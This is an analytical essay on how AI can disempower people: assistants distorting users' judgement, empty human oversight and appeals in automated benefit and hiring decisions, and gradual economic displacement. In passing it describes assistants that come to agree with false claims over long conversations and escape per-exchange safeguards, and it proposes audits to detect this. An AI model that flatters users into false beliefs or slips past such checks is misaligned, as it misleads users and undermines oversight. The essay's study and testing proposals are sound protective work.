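Sharma and colleagues treat regret as a sign that someone acted against their values. But regret also depends on how things turn out. A man who sends his former girlfriend a message written by AI is more likely to feel that it "wasn't me" if she blocks him than if she comes back. The researchers acknowledge that a lack of regret is also weak evidence that someone acted in line with their values, because people can lose touch with their values for years without noticing.

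A more practical test would not require researchers to decide which values are the true ones. Before people consult an assistant about a decision, researchers could ask what matters most to them in making it. Afterwards, researchers could show them how the conversation had influenced them, including any instructions from the operator, along with the best case for the other side. If people still stood by their judgement, there would be little reason to call it distorted. The test would miss slow changes, since someone whose values had shifted over years of use might approve of the result. It would still provide evidence that the Claude.ai study lacks. That study found no actualised distortion of value judgements, so this part of the definition has much weaker support than the part about beliefs.

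### People who prefer to defer

Some people want an assistant to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues judge this deference by its results and warn that it can lead to harm, especially without informed consent or safeguards. They also accept that the high approval ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

The study's principle is sound, but its measurements do not follow it. A user who hands over many decisions gets a severe rating for potential to distort actions, even if the decisions are good and she is glad to be rid of them. One example in the study is a user asking whether to shower or eat first. For someone whose illness makes it hard to start any task, a direct answer may allow her to get on with a day she values. The rate of 1 in 6,000 therefore counts people who delegate heavily, whether or not they came to harm.

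In the test of the preference model, a reply could count as non-disempowering if it refused to answer or directed users back to their own values. An assistant that always did this to protect users' autonomy would frustrate people who had already thought about a question and wanted an opinion, and would override their choice to ask for one.

Deferring to an AI's advice becomes a loss when someone could not tell that the advice had gone wrong, or could not stop following it. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, distinguishes having authority over decisions from feeling free. A user's thumbs up can reflect only the feeling of freedom. A woman who follows an assistant's meal plan will notice if it leaves her hungry. But if she believes the assistant when it says her sister is manipulative, and stops speaking to her sister, she loses contact with the person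 best able to show her that the assistant was wrong.

### Signs in a system design

Training on short-term approval is a warning sign. An inspector can ask which ratings the developer uses and how soon after a reply users give them. Asking users again a month later would reveal messages they regretted sending, but not false beliefs, because people who hold those tend to stay satisfied. To find false beliefs, testers can make claims they know are untrue, keep insisting on them over a long conversation, and see whether the assistant starts to agree. Long conversations matter because Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

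When an assistant confidently judges someone who is absent, it can harm that person as well as the user, because the person loses standing without having their side heard. To check whether the assistant's verdict depends on who asks, testers can describe the same quarrel in two separate conversations, once from each side, and see whether it agrees with the user both times. A better reply would point out what the user's account leaves unclear and help the user decide what to ask the other person.

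A ready-to-send letter contesting a parking fine is harmless, but it is a warning sign when the assistant writes a break-up message or a resignation without first asking what the person wants to say. Testers can write down their main point beforehand and check whether it is still in the final message.

Covert steering can only have an effect if it appears in a chatbot's replies. Velez and colleagues therefore suggest independent audits that look for changes in how a chatbot answers the same questions. Auditors can do this without the operator's cooperation, which they would need to check the training ratings.

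Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that warning people about AI's failures protects them less than letting them experience some in a safe setting, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. Komissarov has taught courses based on this principle but has observed the results only informally. An operator that relies on a warning label or a short course should therefore test whether its users get better at spotting bad advice.

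## Holding a role without real control or a real appeal

Learning to spot an AI's bad advice helps people only if they can act on what they notice. Suppose a city's benefits office uses an AI to recommend whether to continue, cut or stop each household's housing benefit. A caseworker has to confirm every recommendation, and a household that loses money can appeal, so both formally have power over the outcome. But the caseworker may confirm everything because she has no time to check, and then be held responsible for decisions she couldn't influence. The appeal may go to a colleague who reads the same screen, which leaves the household with no real way to change the decision.

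Giving people a role without real power can leave them worse off than giving them no role. If the office openly let the software decide, nobody would blame the caseworker for the software's mistakes, and the household would not spend six weeks on a pointless appeal before going to a lawyer.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it.

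Elish's cases include Air France Flight 447, whose crew had to take over suddenly after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), quotes Elish's observation that people do badly when they have to jump into an emergency at the last minute. It also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described in 1983 the related irony that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

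Sometimes the person in the crumple zone is also at fault. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. But Chin and colleagues recount that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and failed to classify her correctly. US accident investigators also criticised Uber for not doing enough to make sure the driver was watching the road. Blaming the driver alone would overlook the people who designed a job in which she had to stay alert while doing almost nothing.

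*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called *tracing* that helps divide the blame. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a system's behaviour only if they understood it and could influence it. The safety driver could have braked, so she partly meets the condition. A caseworker who has a minute for each file barely meets it, and the manager who set her workload meets it much better.

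### Four ways an overseer can lack control

Chin and colleagues argue that control requires four things: the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to handle whatever arises; and sub-goals that fit the main goal. Someone in an overseer's role can lack any of these.

The caseworker can reject a recommendation about one family, but she may be unable to change the AI's objective. If it treats a one-off redundancy payment as regular income, she has to reject the same mistake each time it appears. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

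The loop can break at any stage. Sensing fails if the caseworker's screen shows only a score, or if she never learns what happened to the families whose benefit she stopped. Deciding fails if nobody has told her what justifies an override, and intervening fails if her manager forbids overrides. Polish employment offices had all three problems between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the algorithm, but they found its results hard to assess and had no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

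Capacity, which Chin and colleagues call *requisite variety*, includes time, skill and the range of possible responses. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. An override button that managers forbid people to press adds only to what the system can do. Too little capacity can also break the loop. Someone overseeing a process too complex for her may become unable to decide and do nothing, which has the same effect as being absent.

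Overseers who have both knowledge and authority can still fail when their goals are misaligned. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which caused widespread injustice, compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax office records and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and, in theory, had the power and understanding to stop wrong ones. The EDPS reports that many staff processed notices without a proper review because managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

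### Seventy-two seconds per case

Suppose the benefits office gives its caseworker 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has

$$\frac{8 \times 60 \times 60}{400} = 72 \text{ seconds}$$

for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48 cases, or 12%, and has to approve the other 352 unread.

If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 20 errors that day. If she picks her 48 cases at random, they include 2.4 of the errors on average. Even if she corrects every error she reaches, the share of wrong decisions falls only from 5% to 4.4%. Checking every case would take 4,000 minutes a day, more time than eight caseworkers have.

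A simulation in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) gives a similar result for shoppers with AI assistants that platforms and sellers can manipulate. When shoppers ignored 10% to 20% of the recommendations, the harm fell by 9% to 20%, and when they ignored half, it fell by 59%. Real shoppers would probably gain less, because the simulated ones always chose the best product when they ignored the AI.

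Confidence scores could help the caseworker catch more errors. If 15 of the 20 errors were among the 48 recommendations with the lowest scores, checking those 48 would let her catch 15 errors instead of two or three. The EDPS recommends such scores, but it also warns that automated systems often cannot detect their own limits. She would still need to check some high-scoring recommendations at random.

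Some checks take longer than others. The EDPS notes, for example, that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. Before setting the workload, an office can measure how long its checks take by timing experienced staff on a sample of cases.

### Whether reviewers correct bad recommendations

Even with enough time, people may not resist bad advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had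 done.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received recommendations from an AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, and the rest used a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the first kind that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those working without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. A reviewer can therefore reject many recommendations and still pass on the AI's bias.

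The experiment is less informative about how people handle an AI's plain mistakes. Using gender and nationality raised the hiring model's measured accuracy from 84.5% to 91.3%, so its discriminatory advice was unfair but often profitable within the experiment. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether professionals would resist such advice even at some loss to themselves. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should override an AI and how their past decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's own summary, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

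*BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment in which people working without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a racially biased AI gave them recommendations, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The 90% figure is the highest rate the experiment found, so the average may have been much lower.

Judges seem more independent, though not clearly more accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. They made errors about who would reoffend at about the same rate as judges without the tool, possibly because their good and bad overrides cancelled out. The review also cites evidence that some judges do better than an algorithm's recommendations. Longer sentences for Black offenders suggest that other judges depart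 from the recommendations because of racial bias.

Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In an earlier experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice about antidepressants made their treatment choices worse when it came with a simple explanation, so explaining a recommendation does not guarantee that people will question it.

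The tasks, incentives and systems in these studies differ too much to give a general rate at which people catch an AI's errors. The rate may also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. An organisation that relies on human review therefore has to measure the rate more than once in its own workplace.

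### An appeal that can change the result

*Contestability* is the degree to which an affected person can challenge a decision and get it changed. A household has to learn about the decision, find the procedure, feel safe using it, reach someone who can alter the result, and get the correction in time. Suppose the benefits office wrongly stops payments to 100 households:

| Stage | Households |
|---|---|
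| Wrongly lost their benefit | 100 |
| Found out how to appeal | 60 |
| Appealed | 30 |
| Won | 24 |
| Got the money before the rent was due | 10 |

The office could truthfully report that 80% of these appeals succeeded, although it corrected only 24% of its errors, and 10% in time. A low number of appeals is also ambiguous. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not appeal because they do not know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them.

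The four requirements for control also apply to the household. The household cannot pursue its goal if the appeal form lists five reasons and none of them is "the AI counted my redundancy payment as wages". It cannot adjust its case if the office never says which evidence was missing. The appeals team may also have a target for closing files, which it can meet fastest by rejecting appeals. Capacity is a particular problem because a faulty AI can wrong a thousand households in a morning. Appeals may then surge when people most need them to work, and an organisation that can deal with one complaint may be unable to deal with a thousand at once.

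An appeal can be real even if it fails. If a courier stole food and loses her appeal after a proper hearing, the procedure has not disempowered her. The appeal would have been empty if proof of her innocence could not have changed the outcome.

Platform workers do sometimes get decisions reversed. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas, in which nearly a third of platform workers said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. It is encouraging that reviews can correct mistakes, but alarming that so many of the original decisions were wrong. These figures also don't show how much pay the workers lost while they waited, or how many of the rest were innocent but gave up.

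### What EU law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) protects both overseers and workers. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively. These staff must have the training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

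Besides rights to information and an explanation, workers get a contact person with whom they can discuss a decision. They can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. The directive prohibits retaliation against workers who complain and requires access to impartial dispute resolution.

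These rules address several ways a role can be empty, but they leave gaps. The requirement for "sufficient human resources" does not set a minimum time per case, so a platform could still try to justify 72 seconds. The article on human review does not require the platform to assign someone other than the original decision-maker, or to keep the account open during the review. Its deadlines can also conflict. Read literally, the article requires the platform to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it, but allows two weeks from the worker's request to reply. A courier who asks for a review on day ten might therefore get a reply on day 24, ten days after the deadline for a correction.

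Most workers do not yet have these rights in national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, of the 27 member states, met the December 2026 deadline, according to Haász (2026), who cites a count by the news site EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Stawiska reports that unions fear some governments will weaken existing labour laws when they introduce the new ones. Regulators can act in some cases without the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

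In other fields, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also make overseers aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary skills.

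*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds that providers have the duty to raise awareness of automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes, such as how an organisation sets up the work and motivates its staff. In the benefits office, the software company could satisfy part of its duty with an on-screen warning while the office went on assigning 400 cases a day.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the oversight duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

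### Whether review legitimises a bad system

Some critics think that human review can do more harm than good because it makes a bad system look acceptable. The EDPS warns that organisations may test their systems less thoroughly if they assume that staff will catch the errors. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers had relied on doctors to notice these errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

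A nominal reviewer may also weaken people's legal protection. The GDPR's main restriction on automated decisions applies to those made without real human involvement, so an office could argue that its caseworker's involvement exempts it. The EDPS recommends that organisations instead treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

These are good reasons not to accept human review as an excuse for deploying a bad system, but they do not show that people would be better off without human review. If the benefits office removed its caseworker, all 20 daily errors would remain, and a family whose situation the designers never foresaw would have nobody to tell. People and algorithms can also work reasonably well together. *Man and machine* cites an analysis of 22 observational studies that linked risk tools to small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending,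 though such studies cannot establish that the tools caused them.

The office should therefore have to show that its AI is accurate enough to use without a reviewer, and should count the reviewer as a benefit only as far as it has measured an improvement. In the workload example, an AI with a 4% error rate and no review would wrong fewer households than the present AI with an overworked caseworker reviewing it. Households would still need someone who has to consider their objections, because standing does not depend only on how often the office is right.

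Giving caseworkers more control can also reduce the households' control. A caseworker who may override the AI for any reason can favour families she likes, much as the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study favoured applicants who suited their preferences. She needs enough authority to correct the AI, and the households need a way to challenge her corrections.

### Signs in a system design

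An inspector can start by dividing the reviewers' working time by the number of cases and comparing the result with the time a careful check takes. The inspector should also find out whether reviewers can override a recommendation without a manager's approval, whether doing so lowers their performance rating, and whether anyone changes the system after repeated overrides for the same reason. If reviewers have to write a justification for overriding the AI but can accept its recommendation with one click, the design discourages them from overriding it.

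The override rate means little by itself. Suppose two offices each receive 400 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrides 20:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 16 | 1 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 4 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 38 |

Both offices have an override rate of 5%, but review removes more than half of the errors in Office A and nearly doubles them in Office B. An inspector can tell such offices apart by planting cases with known answers among the ordinary ones, without letting the planted cases affect real households. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also recommends reading a sample of individual cases, because a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good.

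The inspector should ask how many wrongly treated people appeal, how long they wait, how many get the decision changed, and how often the same error happens to them again. Looking only at filed appeals would miss the 70 households in the example that never appealed, so the inspector also needs to recheck a random sample of unchallenged decisions. Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear each appeal, and should assess the evidence before seeing the AI's recommendation.

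## No longer being needed

*Displacement* is a loss of influence that happens because a system no longer needs someone's contribution. The caseworker who confirms recommendations without reading them has little control, but she can still delay a benefit cut by staying at home, because the benefits office needs her signature. If the office stopped needing it, she would lose that influence.

Suppose an insurance company employs 300 people to settle claims and pays each €1,000 a week. If they strike, 10,000 claims pile up every week, and each delayed claim costs the company €90 in penalties and lost customers. It loses €900,000 a week and saves €300,000 in wages, so it has good reason to negotiate. Then it introduces an AI that settles nine claims in ten. The staff keep their jobs and their pay. A strike now delays only 1,000 claims a week, at a cost of €90,000, and the company is €210,000 better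 off each week the strike lasts.

Nobody has deceived the claims staff, given them new orders or excluded them from anything. They still have a union and a legal right to strike, but the company has little reason to care whether they strike. Displacement therefore differs from the other forms, in which someone usually withholds, distorts or controls something. Power-dependence theory explains the tenant's weakness by her need for her landlord's assistant, but it applies in the other direction here, because the staff are weak when the company doesn't need them.

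Losing influence is different from losing a job. The claims staff lost their influence but kept their jobs. A weaver who loses her job to a machine and finds another just as good may keep as much influence as before. The share of work that AI takes over is also a poor measure of how much influence people lose. If the remaining 1,000 claims were the largest ones, and a week's delay cost €900 for each, a strike would cost the company €900,000, the same as before the AI arrived.

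### The leverage that participation gives

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep large institutions working in human interests. One is explicit, as when people vote, boycott a company or go on strike. The other is implicit, because institutions need human work and thought to function and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The implicit kind is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

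| What people contribute | What they can do by withdrawing it | How AI could weaken this |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Strike, resign, or refuse to join a harmful industry | Employers can use AI labour instead |
| Taxes on what they earn | Resist paying a government that ignores them | Revenue comes from the profits of AI companies |
| Spending and attention | Boycott a product or ignore a political movement | People account for a smaller share of spending, and AI spreads ideas without them |
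| Service as soldiers, police and officials | Refuse an order | Automated weapons, surveillance and administration carry it out |

These contributions are still large. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

Officials' power to refuse orders matters even when they don't use it. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd has to consider whether the soldiers will shoot, and may decide not to give the order. Audiences restrain culture in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to run out of them, which has limited the damage such ideologies can do. If AI systems could keep an ideology going by themselves, that limit would disappear.

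### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, partly because they need people.
2. AI will replace much of this participation, because organisations that rely on people will lose to competitors that don't.
3. Votes, laws and ownership will not fully make up for the loss.
4. A loss of influence in one system will cause losses in the others.
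5. Human influence may therefore shrink until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, even if no AI ever seizes power.

Another claim supporting the third step is that markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. This could happen even if every AI system involved did what its user asked.

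The paper presents its conclusion as a possibility that people can still prevent. It also describes the result as effectively irreversible, but the five steps alone don't establish that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining it.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

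The evidence for the first premise is historical. Kulveit and colleagues draw on work by the sociologist Charles Tilly and others to argue that states extended schooling and political rights when they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. In an interview with Wiblin, their co-author David Duvenaud says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them.

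Slavery is a serious counterexample to the idea that institutions treat people well when they need them. Plantation owners depended heavily on enslaved workers and treated them terribly. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what they contribute, and owners used violence to prevent that. Still, need is one of several things that have made institutions treat people better.

Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need. But this does not show how a state would treat its citizens if it needed none of them, because pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

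The closest existing test is the *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can give the public less attention because they can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further, stating that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are mostly well off by world standards but cannot vote their rulers out. The Gulf states therefore fit the milder version of the argument, in which people stay comfortable but lose political influence.

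Norway fits neither version, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive a government's new source of income. But all of these states still need teachers, police officers and engineers, so none of them shows what would happen if a government needed almost no people.

### Whether AI will replace most participation

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to other work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could also do the work that people would move to.

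Several pressures encourage employers to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas training an expert takes years. Governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI. And once people expect a machine to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it and fewer firms pay for the training, so the profession weakens before the machine can fully replace it.

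Wages could rise for a time even if the premise is true. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first grow as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task. However, the model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero by a fixed date, so it gives no evidence that full automation is coming.

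Sharma and colleagues add an intermediate stage. They expect people to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. For example, a rival insurer's staff might send out whatever letters the AI drafts, and settle five times as many claims as staff who think about each one. The rival could then charge less and win customers. Each letter would still go out under a person's name, but that person would not have made the judgements in it. If such teams win across the economy, important work could drift away from what people value without any fall in employment.

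This is a plausible link between distorted judgement in individuals and a loss of influence for society. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude.ai doesn't test this link, because it covered single conversations and did not compare how teams perform in a market. The mechanism also requires customers not to notice or mind the difference. An insurer that processes claims five times as fast but rejects valid ones may lose the customers its speed attracted.

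### What the figures show by late 2026

People in the United States are still working, with unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the official rate excludes anyone who isn't looking for work. It fell by a tenth of a point even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Over the year, the labour force shrank by 1 million. Retirement, migration and discouragement could each contribute to such a fall, so it is not evidence of displacement by AI. One economist whom Rainey quotes reads the same report as a sign that nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

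Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In a labour force of roughly 170 million, that is about one person in 800 over three and a half years. The number is also not rising steadily. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas separately counted 38,579 such cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

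The count could be too low or too high. It includes only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. But a company may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Using its own model, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. It also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

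The effects seem to be concentrated. Goldman found in August that they were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Young people may be affected most. A Stanford study found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than expected (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). If companies mainly stop hiring beginners, a count of layoffs will miss most of the change.

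Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers and that companies will wait for a recession to make the cuts, as they have done with earlier kinds of automation, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). Sceptics in Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* reply that bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, employment could hold up for years, but, as with the insurer's claims staff, it would be weaker evidence that employers need the people they employ.

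Counting the tasks that still involve people is also not enough to tell how much those people are needed. Suppose a software company finds that nine in ten of its code changes need an engineer to steer or contribute, although AI writes most of the code. If the engineers left, most changes would presumably stop. But a change that needed one sentence of instruction counts the same as one that took an engineer a week, so the company can't tell from this figure how many engineers it needs or how quickly it could replace them.

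The employment figures make it hard to argue that AI has already displaced people on a large scale. They are weak evidence about the future, since only a quarter of US workplaces used AI in late 2026. They also don't measure people's influence, which is what the argument is about. For example, they don't show how much a strike now costs employers.

### Whether votes and ownership are enough

A government that no longer needs its citizens' work may still have to win their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of legal company for AI agents, responds to the disempowerment argument by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that the state can tax AI and redistribute the money.

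*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of self-described rough notes, adds that people will keep their property. If nobody earns wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and well-behaved AI advisers can invest it for them. People's spending will still determine which films and products succeed, and heads of government will still have their formal powers. According to the essay, most people could therefore lose influence, but that influence would probably pass to a small group of owners and officials. It describes the disempowerment of everyone as unlikely unless AI systems are *misaligned*, meaning they pursue aims their developers and users do not want.

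If this objection is right, humanity as a whole would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, but nearly everyone outside that small group would still be displaced. People who live on wages would therefore have much the same reason to worry whether the critic or the original argument is right.

In the discussion below the essay, Kulveit questions whether formal power remains real power. The British state collects taxes and does much else in the name of a king who has little say in it. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and several of his successors gave way because they feared something similar. The British monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it gives little support to the idea that powerful people will fail to notice that they are losing power.

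A third participant pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has nothing to fall back on. The state enforces property rights, so people would depend much more on its goodwill once wages disappear. The essay suggests giving everyone a sum of money that they must invest and letting them spend only the returns, which would avoid a political fight over redistribution every year. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could still confiscate the investments.

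People might also use AI to defend their interests. According to the essay, handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could increase people's control over their situation, because the AI would be more competent and less selfish than human decision-makers. But an AI has to be aligned with someone in particular. If a ministry's AI serves the ministry, voters and even the minister may be unable to redirect it.

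*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a further difficulty with personal AI representatives. It compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a city, where humans make all the important decisions and some of the monkeys have human advocates. Even if every advocate is sincere, the monkeys' influence would depend on what their advocates could offer the city, and an advocate for someone who contributes nothing has little to bargain with. The paper also asks whether giving each community in an arms race a brilliant AI diplomat could stop the race, or whether the diplomats would just find cleverer ways to threaten one another.

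### Whether losses spread, and who resists

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can do harm, although people usually expect them to let each correct the others, as when governments regulate companies. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to influence both laws and public attitudes. Even a sincere correction can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains economic power over them, and they no longer have any over it.

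Other papers propose different starting points. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, because people judge both governments and markets by the values they absorb from it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments rush to deal with visible crises and neglect the decline in participation, which is too slow to cause one. Both papers argue for ways a decline could spread, but neither measures whether one has begun. The same connections could also help prevent a decline. Voters who still have power could protect wages, and well-paid workers could fund the parties and newspapers that protect the vote.

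Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops this into the general criticism that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, so society appears as an onlooker. History suggests that people fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also differ, and the European Union's stronger social protections might absorb job losses that cause unrest elsewhere.

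People's beliefs about AI can matter more here than its actual effects. Jedlička notes that the true cause of a layoff is less important politically than what the public blames for it. On that view, the 208,000 layoffs have political weight even if AI caused only some of them. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which expectations about advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

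The criticism succeeds against the claim that influence would decline smoothly and uniformly. It is weaker against the claim that people could end up without influence, since Jedlička accepts that resistance can fail and even strengthen those in power, and does not specify when it would succeed. The Luddites' impact was short-lived.

Resistance also depends on leverage, which displacement removes. The Hollywood writers could strike because the studios needed scripts. The insurer's staff could have demanded a binding agreement before the AI arrived, but a year later their strike would have saved the company money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the slow pace is a reason for calm, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and can respond then. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends that governments tax AI early, while they still have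 a reason to care about their citizens. The second view seems stronger to the extent that displacement does remove leverage, because people may well understand their situation better later but will have less to bargain with.

### Signs in a system design

The main thing to find out is what would stop if the people in a system withdrew, and whether the answer is changing. This is the withdrawal test turned round, with the AI left on and the people absent. An inspector can use records of past strikes, holidays and staff shortages, or run a drill on invented cases. For the insurer, the results might look like this:

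| If the claims staff stay away for a week | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims delayed | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the delays | €900,000 | €360,000 | €90,000 |
| Wages saved | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Effect on the company | Loses €600,000 | Loses €60,000 | Gains €210,000 |

Headcount and pay are the same in all three years, so an annual report would show no change. But by year 3 the staff have lost nine-tenths of their leverage, and they have little time left to trade the rest for something more durable, such as board seats or a contract that stays in force after further automation.

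The test should run for longer than a week where possible, because some work, such as correcting the AI's rare mistakes or training new staff, may seem unnecessary until errors accumulate. If an employer stops hiring beginners, that is also an early sign that it expects to need fewer people, even if it dismisses nobody.

Where officials carry out decisions, the inspector should ask what happens when one of them refuses. The refusal has force if the system waits, but the official has become dispensable if the system sends the case to a more compliant colleague or completes the action automatically. A law requiring a person to approve each decision can preserve some of the officials' leverage, but only if the employer cannot quickly replace anyone who refuses.

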